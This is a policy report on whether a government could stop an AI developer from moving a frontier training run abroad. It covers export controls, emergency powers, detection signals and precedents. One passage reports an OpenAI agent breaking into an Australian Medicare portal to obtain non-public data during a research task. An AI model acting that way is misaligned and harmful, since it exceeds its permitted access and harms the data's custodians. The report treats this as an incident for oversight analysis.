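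Developers say agents now write much of their code, but code is only part of the work, and the amount an agent writes doesn't show how many people a company could do without. People also misjudge their own gains. In a 2025 trial by METR, a research group that measures AI abilities, experienced programmers thought AI tools had sped them up when the tools had slowed them down. The tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date, but the warning about self-reported gains still applies.

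If a halt order took away its own agents, the developer could use an open model on its own chips. *K2-Horizon* gives some idea of what open models can do. Its largest model scored 65.3 on Toolathlon-Verified, a test of using software tools, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. On a test of understanding large collections of code without internet access, it scored 48.4, about half the maximum but the best of the five open models compared. The team that built the model reported these results, and neither test involves running a cluster.

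Agents might help most with tacit knowledge. An agent that has spent a year fixing faults alongside engineers leaves a written record of each attempt, including the failures that people rarely document. The developer could copy that record abroad with its code, and a new team could search it. This would weaken the protection a government gets when key staff refuse to move. There appear to be no public tests of how well this works, and the record would cover only the faults someone had asked an agent to fix.

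For now, it seems safer to assume that agents let a developer finish a run with perhaps half the usual staff than that they replace the experts entirely. Halving the team would make little difference to an offshore continuation, which needs few people abroad anyway. It would help a foreign takeover more, since the partner might have to recruit 10 to 25 experienced people instead of 20 to 50. A full exit would still require the researchers who decide what to train next, and they would have to be willing to move.

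## Legal powers to stop a transfer and how fast they have been used

A US developer that sends its model's weights to a cluster abroad has exported them, even if it owns the cluster and only its own staff can log in. Most exports need no license, though, and since 19 November 2026 no standing rule has applied specifically to AI weights. The government can still send a single company a letter requiring it to get a license. In June 2026 such a letter led Anthropic to take its two newest models offline within hours.

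### What counts as an export

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces, define an export as sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner. The item can be a crate of chips, a file or the contents of an engineer's laptop. It does not matter who owns the item once it arrives, so copying weights to the developer's own server abroad is an export. BIS took this view in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which required a license to send the most advanced weights to "any end user in any destination". BIS accepted that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers, but wanted them to do so only under strict security conditions.

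Since 2016, BIS has not treated sending or storing unclassified technology or software as an export if it stays encrypted from end to end and nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. A developer might therefore keep an encrypted backup abroad without having exported it. Training on that backup would not fall under this exception, because the chips have to work on decrypted data.

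If a company shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign national in the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. The rule exempts permanent residents and refugees but covers engineers on work visas. A frontier developer probably employs many such engineers, so export controls can also disrupt work at its headquarters.

Whether an export needs a license depends on the type of item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Items that BIS has not put in a specific category can go to most countries without a license. The table shows how these rules apply to what a developer would send or use when moving a training run. The last column assumes an American company, an ordinary destination and no letter from BIS.

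| What crosses the border | Is it an export? | License needed in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights copied to a server abroad | Yes | Usually not |
| Technical data, such as unpublished training code and methods | Yes, including when foreign staff see it in the US | Usually not |
| Answers from a model running in the US | No under older guidance, yes according to the June 2026 letter | Usually not |
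| Computing rented from a data center abroad | No | No |

The third row is the most disputed. When a customer in Paris sends a question to a model in Virginia, the weights never leave Virginia. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. BIS has also advised that providing computing capacity falls outside the regulations (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026), but its November rule now limits remote access for Chinese companies.

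Export law therefore does little to restrict a training run once the files are abroad. Training is not an export, and neither is logging in to a foreign cluster, but sending new code there is. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also lets the president regulate what GAO, Congress's auditor, called "certain high-risk activities of U.S. persons". Those activities include helping with weapons of mass destruction and supporting foreign military intelligence, but not ordinary AI training.

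### The rule on weights, 2025 to 2026

BIS created the first export category for AI weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The category, 4E091, covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes three exclusions:

- Published weights were exempt.
- So were closed models less powerful than the most powerful published one, measured by training operations.
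- A developer could build a closed model on published weights without a license if the extra training stayed within 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the total, whichever was higher.

BIS thought that no existing model met the definition yet. Grok 4 would have been at five times the threshold, and the outside estimate for Mythos is thirteen times the threshold. Exporting either model would have required a license unless someone had published the weights of a model trained with more computing. BIS would normally have refused a license for any country outside a short list of allies.

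The rule also covered weights trained abroad on chips or servers subject to US export rules, a category that includes nearly all advanced Nvidia chips. So if a developer had moved a training run to Abu Dhabi and continued it there on such chips, the new weights would have come under the same licensing system as weights trained in Texas.

The rule never took practical effect. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Its text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In May 2026 GAO concluded that the announcement had only started the process of withdrawing the rule, and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Commerce should have sent to Congress.

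BIS removed 4E091 on 19 November 2026, along with the claim over weights trained abroad (Holland & Knight). The replacement had taken 18 months. BIS kept its worldwide claim over advanced chips made with American technology (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The government therefore still has strong control over the hardware a developer would use abroad, but no general rule on the files the developer would send there.

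The quickest tool left for controlling weights is the is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs a license for particular exports. The letter takes effect on receipt, with no public notice or comment. The November rule added a new power to send such letters, which WilmerHale describes as covering specified items going to certain persons or destinations. Mayer Brown suggests a broader route, a holding category called 0Y521 in which BIS can place a newly worrying technology while it works out permanent rules. BIS could use it to control several developers' models at once.

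### The June 2026 order

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic publicly released Fable 5, a version of the more capable Mythos 5 with safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model beforehand and approved the release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

Three days later, on Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Until further notice, the company needed a license to provide either model to any destination or to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Under the 2018 act, criminal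 penalties can reach 20 years in prison and $1 million per violation.

Anthropic could not quickly tell which of its users were foreign, so it shut off both models for everyone that night. Its other models stayed available. The company believed the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. It argued that the flaws found this way were minor and that other public models could find them too. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the way Anthropic had responded to problems with the release.

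On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and the next day the company's technical staff met Commerce Department officials. On 26 June a second government letter exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. It also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees, whom the first had barred two weeks earlier. Fable 5 remained restricted.

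Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Access to Fable 5 began to return on 1 July. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions later in July, according to a Mondaq article about choosing between American and Chinese models.

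The government did not always need an order. On 26 June OpenAI said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its next models first to a small group of partners.

An order like the June one could also disrupt training badly. If a third of a model team were foreign nationals, a letter covering an unreleased model would remove them from the work overnight, wherever the clusters are. The developer could apply for licenses, as the 12 June letter allowed, but the exemption for Anthropic's staff took two weeks, with senior officials involved almost daily. A letter would also have to name the right model. Lutnick's covered "the Mythos or Fable models", and a developer could argue that it didn't cover a successor with a different name.

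### Doubts about the legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two powers. The first, under the 2018 act, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, under a regulation, lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or certain other countries.

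Mayer Brown finds problems with both. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something, and the letter did not identify what these models were needed for. The military intelligence rule is tied to particular countries, so using it to require a license for every foreign person, Canadians included, was unprecedented. Congress was also still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that lawmakers thought BIS did not already have it.

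An order that stopped a developer from sending weights abroad would be easier to defend legally. The strongest objection in June was that using a model over the internet is not an export, and that would not apply when a company transmits the file itself. Whether weights count as technology would remain open to dispute, but BIS had already treated them as technology in 4E091. If BIS used the military intelligence rule again, it would still have to explain why a data center in, say, Norway posed a risk of diversion to China or Russia.

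A developer could also claim that its weights are protected speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers that question open and recommends building protections for speech into any licensing system. In the closest precedent, Daniel Bernstein sued in 1995 over the license he needed to publish his encryption source code. An appeals court ruled for him in 1999 but later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and by then the government had loosened the rules. The speech claim would be weaker for a developer moving a training run, because it would be trying to keep its weights secret, whereas Bernstein wanted to publish his code.

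### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the main legal basis for US financial sanctions. It lets a president freeze property and block transactions in which a foreign country or foreign national has any interest, if the property or the person handling it is under US jurisdiction. To use these powers, the president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from outside the country. The government can freeze property while it is still investigating.

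Some reasons for a halt meet that condition more easily than others. If the government feared that China would steal a model from a foreign data center, the threat would clearly come from abroad. If it feared that the model might escape its developer's control, the threat would start in California, and the president would have to stress what could happen once the weights left. Courts have rarely questioned a president's judgment that an emergency exists, so a court probably would not strike down an order on this condition alone.

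A relocation would easily meet the requirement for a foreign interest. In an offshore continuation, the government could prohibit the developer from paying a foreign data center, because the operator has an interest in the contract. The prohibition would also bind American banks and suppliers. A full exit would leave the developer more exposed in one respect, because once its parent company was foreign, the president could freeze whatever it still had in the United States, including bank accounts and chips.

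IEEPA's reach over data is less certain. The act does not let a president restrict the export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format, an exception Congress wrote with books, films and news in mind. The US rules on bulk transfers of personal data, which rest on IEEPA, apply the exception only to expressive material, and on that reading it would not cover model weights. But no court appears to have decided whether it does, and judges have used the exception to block restrictions on apps.

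In August 2020 President Trump used IEEPA to order a ban on transactions with the owner of TikTok. On 27 September, a federal judge suspended the ban on new downloads hours before it was due to start. He found that the government had probably exceeded its powers because people use the app to share information. For an AI project, blocking payments would be legally safer than blocking the transfer of model weights, since a court could find that the weights are protected as information and still let the government cut off payments for rent and electricity.

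Presidents can also use IEEPA quickly. Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979, and President Carter froze the Iranian government's assets ten days later, on the morning that Iran threatened to withdraw its deposits from American banks. In 2022 the United States froze the Russian central bank's assets four days after the invasion of Ukraine. Both cases involved bank deposits, which a few regulated companies could freeze immediately. The personal data rules required a new system of controls and took much longer. They took effect 405 days after President Biden ordered them in February 2024.

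### How quickly other orders took effect

The April 2025 letter about Nvidia's H20 chip worked much like the one to Anthropic. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within the limits on sales to China. On 9 April BIS told the company that it needed a license anyway, effective immediately. The only public record of the letter is Nvidia's securities filing. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. In July, about 14 weeks later, the government reversed the decision, again without publishing a document.

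The US government's response time is hard to measure because the starting point is unclear. Nvidia had been selling the H20 for more than a year, but calls for a ban grew after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Counting from that release, the government took 79 days to act. Its letter to Nvidia stopped new sales immediately, but the chips already in China stayed there.

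The Dutch order over Nexperia is closer to a relocation, because officials feared a company was moving its technology abroad. Nijmegen-based Nexperia makes simple chips used in cars. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, had been under US trade restrictions since December 2024. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 law for the first time and forbade Nexperia to change its assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year without his approval. An Amsterdam court provisionally suspended the chief executive the next day, at the request of other Nexperia executives.

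American officials warned the Dutch government about Nexperia's Chinese leadership in June, more than three months before the order. The United States extended its trade restrictions to subsidiaries like Nexperia only the day before the order, but the Dutch government denied that this prompted its decision. The public learned of the order on 12 October, nearly two weeks after the minister signed it.

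The order bound Nexperia in the Netherlands but could not control its Chinese operations. On 4 October, China banned exports from the company's Chinese factories, which finish most of its chips. The Chinese unit told its staff they did not have to follow instructions from headquarters in Nijmegen. Carmakers warned of shortages, and on 19 November the minister suspended his order. A foreign partner that already held a model's weights could break away in the same way, especially if its own government supported it.

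The table counts the days in each case. The starting event is the one that most plausibly prompted the order.

| Order | Starting event | Days until the order | Order to effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian assets, 1979 | Embassy seizure | 10 | Same day | About 14 months |
| Russian central bank, 2022 | Invasion of Ukraine | 4 | Same day | — |
| Nvidia H20, 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | 79 | Same day | About 14 weeks |
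| Nexperia, 2025 | US warnings in June | More than 90 | Same day | 50 days |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Release of Fable 5 | 3 | Same day | 18 days |

Every order took effect the day the government issued it, so almost all the delay came before that, while officials learned of the problem and decided what to do. The June 2026 case was quick partly because the government already knew the model and had contacts at the company, and because the event that prompted the order was public. A government trying to stop a move abroad might have no public event to react to.

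The last step looks fast partly because the companies obeyed. Anthropic and Nvidia are American companies with a great deal to lose, and neither tested how the government would respond to a refusal. A letter also cannot undo an export that was legal when it happened. If a developer had copied its weights to a foreign site on 11 June, a letter on 12 June could have barred it from sending them on to another country or giving them to someone else, but would not by itself have required it to delete them.

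### How quickly courts have suspended orders

A developer under an order could ask a federal judge to suspend it. Recent judges who granted suspensions mostly did so four to eight weeks after the order was issued.

- On 27 February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply chain risk. A district court suspended parts of both measures 27 days later, according to Mondaq.
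- In 2020 judges suspended the restrictions on the messaging app WeChat after 44 days and those on TikTok after 52. In both cases they acted just before the restrictions took effect.
- In 2021 a judge took 57 days to suspend an investment ban on the phone maker Xiaomi, which the Defense Department had linked to the Chinese military.
- The Court of International Trade ruled against Trump's emergency tariffs in May 2025, 56 days after he announced the broadest of them. An appeals court put that ruling on hold the next day, and the tariffs stayed in force until the Supreme Court held in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorize tariffs.

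None of these orders was an export control under the 2018 act. Judges have less room to review those controls because the act exempts them from the ordinary procedure for challenging agencies, so a company has to argue that the government exceeded its legal powers or broke the Constitution. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, argued that the June order exceeded the government's legal powers, but Commerce lifted the order before any reported ruling. Anthropic chose to negotiate instead of suing (HSF Kramer, 2026).

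In an emergency, a judge can act much faster, suspending a government order within a day or two through a temporary restraining order. A suspension would matter more for weights than for tariffs or phone apps, because reinstating the order later would not retrieve weights already copied abroad. On a fast connection, a developer could copy a full checkpoint in under an hour. Government lawyers would therefore have to ask the judge to delay any suspension until an appeals court had considered it.

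## Signs that a developer is preparing to move

The orders described in the previous section took effect the day governments issued them, so most of a government's delay in responding would come before it knows that a move is under way. A developer needs outside help to prepare a move, so data center owners, chip sellers, banks and lawyers would each see part of the preparations, as would the developer's own staff, often months before training starts abroad. But few of them have to tell the home government, and nearly everything they see also happens when an AI company is simply growing.

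### Who would notice, and when

The table groups the signs by the part of the move they belong to. The times are judgments based on estimates in earlier sections.

| Part of the move | Sign | Who sees it first | Time before training | Usual innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal seat | New parent company abroad | Lawyers, auditors, tax offices | 6 to 18 months | Lower taxes |
| Legal seat | Foreign affiliate receives code, patents or model licenses | Auditors, later tax offices | 3 to 12 months | Tax planning, local sales |
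| Funding | Foreign lenders or investors replace American ones | Banks | 3 to 12 months | Ordinary fundraising |
| Computing | Chips ordered for a foreign site | Chip seller | 6 weeks to 6 months | More customers |
| Computing | Large lease abroad | Cloud provider or data center owner | 1 to 4 months | More customers, cheap power |
| Staff | Relocation offers | Employees | 1 to 6 months | New office |
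| Staff | Visa and sponsorship applications | Host country's immigration office | 1 week to 3 months | New office, personal choice |
| Bring-up | Foreign cluster set up for training | Operator's engineers | 1 to 8 weeks | Experiments, cheap power |
| Copying | Large outbound transfer | Developer's security staff, cloud provider | Hours to days | Backups, a new model for foreign customers |

The signs that give the longest warning occur mostly in a full exit. In an offshore continuation, the company and most of its staff stay where they are, so the only signs come from computing, bring-up and copying. If the developer already has a prepared site, it may have signed the lease years earlier, and the first new sign could be a file transfer that takes less than an hour.

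A foreign cluster set up for pretraining is probably the most informative sign in the table, because serving customers does not require one. Its power use also jumps up and down as thousands of chips work in step, while power use for serving follows customers' daily habits. A cluster set up for reinforcement learning is a weaker sign, because it looks much more like one that serves customers.

Colocation companies in Malaysia, which supply the building and power but not the chips, may have little idea who uses the computing, according to an analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Most operators have also signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company, ran Nvidia chips in a Johor data center for the Chinese company Alibaba (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia to put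 data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*). When the allegation appeared, Malaysia's trade ministry had no details of operators' Chinese customers. The US government would usually know even less about a Johor data center than the Malaysian government does.

A frontier developer has only a few large suppliers, so asking them is a good way to learn whether it is preparing to move. Anthropic relies on Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Broadcom for computing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, and it also rents from SpaceX. All five are American companies that the US government can question directly. Questioning them would not help detect a lease from a foreign owner such as G42.

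### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an agency learns of 500 large foreign leases by AI companies, and 10 of them are preparations for a move. Both numbers are invented, and the true number of moves could be zero. The agency watches for a sign that appears in 90% of real moves and 20% of ordinary leases. It would flag 9 of the 10 moves, but also 98 of the 490 ordinary leases:

share of alarms that are real = 9 / (9 + 98) = 8%

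An agency that relied on this sign would detect nearly every move, but eleven out of twelve alarms would be false. The next table shows the results of waiting for more signs or looking for one that rarely appears in ordinary business.

| What triggers the alarm | Moves flagged, out of 10 | Ordinary leases flagged, out of 490 | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign (90% of moves, 20% of ordinary leases) | 9 | 98 | 8% |
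| Two such signs together | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| Three such signs together | 7 | 4 | 65% |
| One rarer sign (50% of moves, 1% of ordinary leases) | 5 | 5 | 50% |

The rows for two and three signs are calculated as if ordinary companies showed each sign independently, which overstates the value of additional signs. A company that opens an office in Abu Dhabi will probably rent chips, set up an affiliate and apply for visas there in the same few months, all for the same innocent reason. Three signs of growth may therefore be little better evidence of a move than one. The rarer sign is useful, even though it misses half the moves, because so few ordinary leases show it. Such a sign might be relocation offers to most of a pretraining team, or the transfer of an unreleased model's full checkpoint, since serving customers requires only the weights.

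After a government threatens a halt order, a much larger share of new leases could be preparations for a move. If that share rose from 2% to 20%, the common sign in the first row would correctly indicate a planned move 53% of the time. An agency should take the same lease more seriously in the weeks around an order, and should know beforehand what each developer normally rents abroad.

False alarms matter less if the first response causes little disruption. Asking a developer what a lease is for takes only a phone call, whereas the June 2026 letter to Anthropic cut off every customer's access to two models. An 8% chance of a move might justify a call, but it would hardly justify a letter with that effect.

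### Disclosure duties in December 2026

| Source of information | Status | Who receives it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market filings | In force for listed companies | The public | 4 business days for some large deals, otherwise up to about 4 months |
| California's frontier AI law | In force | State emergency office | 15 days for serious incidents, 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | State regulators | 72 hours for safety incidents |
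| Monthly chip reports for five countries | In force | US Commerce Department | A few days to 5 weeks |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Outside evaluators | Possibly the same day |
| Chip-location checks | Optional | Usually the chips' owner | — |
| Malaysian data center disclosure | Planned | Malaysian government | — |

Anthropic has been a listed company since 19 November, so US rules require it to report certain large contracts and lease obligations within four business days if they are material, meaning important enough to matter to an investor. A foreign lease large enough to finish a training run might not be material. This report estimated earlier that 100,000 H100s would cost between $620 million and $1.8 billion for three months. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that Anthropic already has $69.8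 billion of purchases and leases due within 12 months, so the lease would add about 1% to 3% to that total. If Anthropic did not report the lease separately, it might first show up in the company's annual report, due by the end of March 2027.

Anthropic's October prospectus lists commitments to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business by 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A new supplier on that list would be worth asking about. The total for an existing supplier is weak evidence of location, since a contract with Amazon could cover chips in Virginia or in Bahrain.

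Filings are much better at revealing a full exit. A listed company that wanted a foreign parent would normally have to publish a detailed proposal and hold a shareholder vote. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes, so they could probably win the vote, but everyone else would have weeks or months of notice. OpenAI is not listed yet, and Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1, more on “Mo’ Money & Mo’ Problems”*, expects it to list in 2027.

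The state laws concern safety incidents, not relocation. California's law covers the theft of weights if it leads to death or injury, but a developer copying its own weights abroad would not count as an incident. Employees would see several of the signs first, and the law protects some employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. However, that protection mainly covers staff who work on safety risks, not a network engineer who receives a relocation offer.

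Chip shipments are the sign most visible to the US government. It requires a license before advanced chips go to more than 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). For Malaysia and four other countries, American companies can instead file monthly reports, which are due by the first business day of the following month, according to National Law Review. The government would therefore learn by 4 January 2027 of chips that reached Johor, Malaysia, on 1 December 2026. It would receive neither a license application nor a report for most shipments to Norway, Portugal or Japan, and neither document would show whether a developer later switched the chips from serving customers to training.

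The November rule is a precedent for covering such a switch. If a foreign data center starts to provide more than a set amount of computing to Chinese companies, it needs US permission, even for chips it installed earlier. WilmerHale says a chip exporter must presume a violation if the data center will not supply enough information about its customers. The US government could try to write a similar rule for large training runs by American developers abroad, though WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether the law supports every part of the November rule.

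In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have given more warning. American companies would have had to report every quarter on any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and any very large cluster, that they planned for the next six months. These reports would at least have given the government a record of each developer's normal plans, but BIS does not appear to have put the proposal into force.

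Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer, could notice a change of plan sooner than any regulator. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic has committed to accept them even if other developers do not, but it wants the rest of the industry to join before it slows development. No public terms appear to require these evaluators to inform a government, and it is unclear whether they would see contracts for computing abroad.

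Chip-location checks would add little to detecting a planned relocation. Nvidia has developed optional software that can estimate which country a chip is in, and members of Congress have proposed making such checks compulsory. Compulsory checks would help against smuggling, but in a relocation the chips would often be at the location listed in their export papers, and the government would need to know what they were being used for.

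Malaysia's planned disclosure of GPU imports and power use comes closer, because it would cover data centers after the chips arrive. It would apply only to GPUs under US export controls, and the ministry drafting the bill expects to bring it to Parliament in 2027. Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects, and 55 are operating, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Power use could reveal that a site imported far more chips than it seems to be running, but it cannot give a reliable chip count. The minister has not said whether operators must list models and serial numbers or whether officials will inspect sites. He did say that US authorities could check details with his government, so they would probably learn something only after asking.

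### How long recent incidents took to reach governments

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance, to get data that was not public. Someone at OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline from the Australian Computer Society, uses almost 100 pages of official emails and messages to show how the news travelled.

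OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 55 days after it happened, following a review of billions of agent runs. It emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, 29 days later, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the country's signals intelligence agency that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, 93 days after the breach.

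On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehavior by its models, along with six incident reports, but it did not include this incident. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* notes that incidents affecting other organizations go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at an Australian parliamentary hearing on 6 October and said the company would now notify affected parties immediately. He also supported mandatory reporting of breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). By then, OpenAI was checking agent tests back to November 2025, so more incidents could come to light almost a year after they happened.

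A planned move resembles this case only in part. For the first 55 days, nobody at OpenAI had noticed what its agent did. Executives planning a move would know from the start, as would dozens of staff and suppliers, any of whom might tell the government. The next 29 days are a better guide, because the company knew and the government did not. However, OpenAI seems to have been slow rather than secretive, and it eventually reported the breach itself. A developer trying to escape a halt order would have a strong reason never to report its move.

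The last nine days, between the email and word reaching the prime minister's office, are the most relevant here, because a tip about a move would also have to get from whoever received it to someone able to act. Services Australia spent much of that time checking the flaw, and it had rated the incident as low in impact. A report that a developer was copying an unreleased model abroad might be passed on faster, especially if it reached export control officials who already knew the company. A government could in advance name one office that reads its messages at night and on weekends, so that an engineer or cloud provider would know where to send such a report.

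## AI companies that have already moved work abroad

Nobody appears to have moved a frontier training run abroad to escape a halt order. The closest precedent comes from Chinese companies. After the United States cut off their supply of the best chips, they rented chips in other countries, trained models there and brought the results home. Their experience shows how long parts of a move take, and how long the US government took to close a gap it already knew about. One Chinese start-up, Manus, also moved its headquarters and core staff, and Beijing later tried to regain control.

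### Four engineers and 80 terabytes

In early March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard drives in their luggage. The drives held 80 TB of spreadsheets, images and video clips for training an AI model (Huang and Lin, 2025, *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs*, Wall Street Journal). Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center. If each server held eight chips, as is usual, the cluster had about 2,400 chips.

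The company used drives because it expected an internet transfer to take months. Sending 80 TB at 100 Gbit/s takes less than two hours, so the company's connection must have been far slower. At 100 Mbit/s, for example, the transfer would take about two and a half months.

Engineers in China spent more than eight weeks before the flight improving the datasets and adjusting the training program, because they knew major changes would be hard once the data had left the country. Eight weeks isn't an exact measure of how much time the move added. The engineers would have done some of that work for a run at home, and the company had been using the same data center since July 2024, so it already had a prepared site or something close to one.

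By the time the article appeared on 12 June, the engineers were back in China with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters. The project had taken roughly five months, including preparation. The model's quality is not publicly known.

Nvidia and its vendors began checking their customers more strictly in late 2024. According to Huang and Lin, the checks led the AI company to work through a different subsidiary, but the work continued. Six days after the article, Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken Malaysian law, but that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods there, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). In July, Malaysia began to require permits for exporting American AI chips, which did not affect companies renting them inside the country.

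### Alibaba and ByteDance in Southeast Asia

Larger companies also moved training abroad after April 2025, when the US government began requiring a license for Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China. Two people with direct knowledge described a steady increase in offshore training since then. Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their latest language models in Southeast Asia, according to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a reprint from the Financial Times.

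The companies typically leased data centers that non-Chinese firms owned and operated. Ownership mattered because a US rule from November 2023 required a license to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the company's data center was in another country. Alibaba would therefore have needed a license to put its own chips in Malaysia, while a Malaysian data center owner could install the same chips without one and let Alibaba use them remotely.

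Some of the work stayed in China. China does not let its tech companies send private data abroad, so they had to customize models on Chinese clients' data within the country. DeepSeek also trained in China, partly because it had stockpiled many Nvidia chips before the US bans. The companies increasingly used Chinese chips to answer users' questions, where slower chips were acceptable, and kept the scarce foreign capacity for training and for customers outside China.

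The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If China has about 2 million H100-equivalents at home, a tenth of the world's total, a one-quarter share would mean its companies rent roughly 700,000 more abroad. That is seven times the 100,000 this report assumes is needed to finish a frontier run, though many companies share the rented computing and much of it probably serves customers.

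### Three years from warning to rule

US officials saw the gap early. Thea Kendler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told Huang and Lin that remote access by Chinese companies "was something we were consistently concerned about". The earliest clear written sign of this concern seems to be from October 2023, when BIS tightened its chip controls and asked for public comments on how to deal with Chinese customers who used the chips through cloud services.

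The table counts the days from each event until the rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026.

| Date | Event | Days until the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | First broad controls on selling advanced AI chips to China | 1,504 |
| 25 October 2023 | BIS publishes its request for comments on cloud access | 1,121 |
| 13 May 2025 | Commerce drops the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule | 555 |
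| 12 June 2025 | The Wall Street Journal describes the Malaysian case | 525 |
| 31 May 2026 | BIS confirms that the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned companies still applies | 172 |

The Diffusion Rule might have closed the gap sooner. Kendler said the rule would have required foreign buyers to accept conditions on how they used the chips, possibly including a ban on Chinese customers. When the Trump administration dropped the rule, it warned American companies to guard against the use of their chips to train Chinese models, but the leases continued.

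Because the Biden administration had moved part of the 2023 requirement into the Diffusion Rule, dropping the rule also left exporters unsure whether that part was still in force. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) said that it was. The guidance concerned chips supplied to Chinese-owned companies. It did not mention renting, and it said that bona fide data center operators could keep using the chips they had.

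BIS had reasons to hesitate over the rule, which would contradict its earlier advice on selling computing time. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also lobbied for the Remote Access Security Act, which would have settled the question. The House passed versions of the act in September 2024 and January 2026, but it never became law. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, as BIS (2026) acknowledged in its announcement. WilmerHale reads this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

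A scandal was probably the deciding factor behind the US rule. According to Stan (2026), *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the rule came a week after Jensen Huang briefly resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. He had admitted to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company that US officials suspect of helping Nvidia chips reach China.

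### What the rule covers

The rule requires a license for any data center outside the United States that gives a company headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). For one chip:

TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

For an H100 this gives about 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the limit of 12 million equals 750 H100s. If the 300 servers in Malaysia held H100s, they would have been at about three times the limit.

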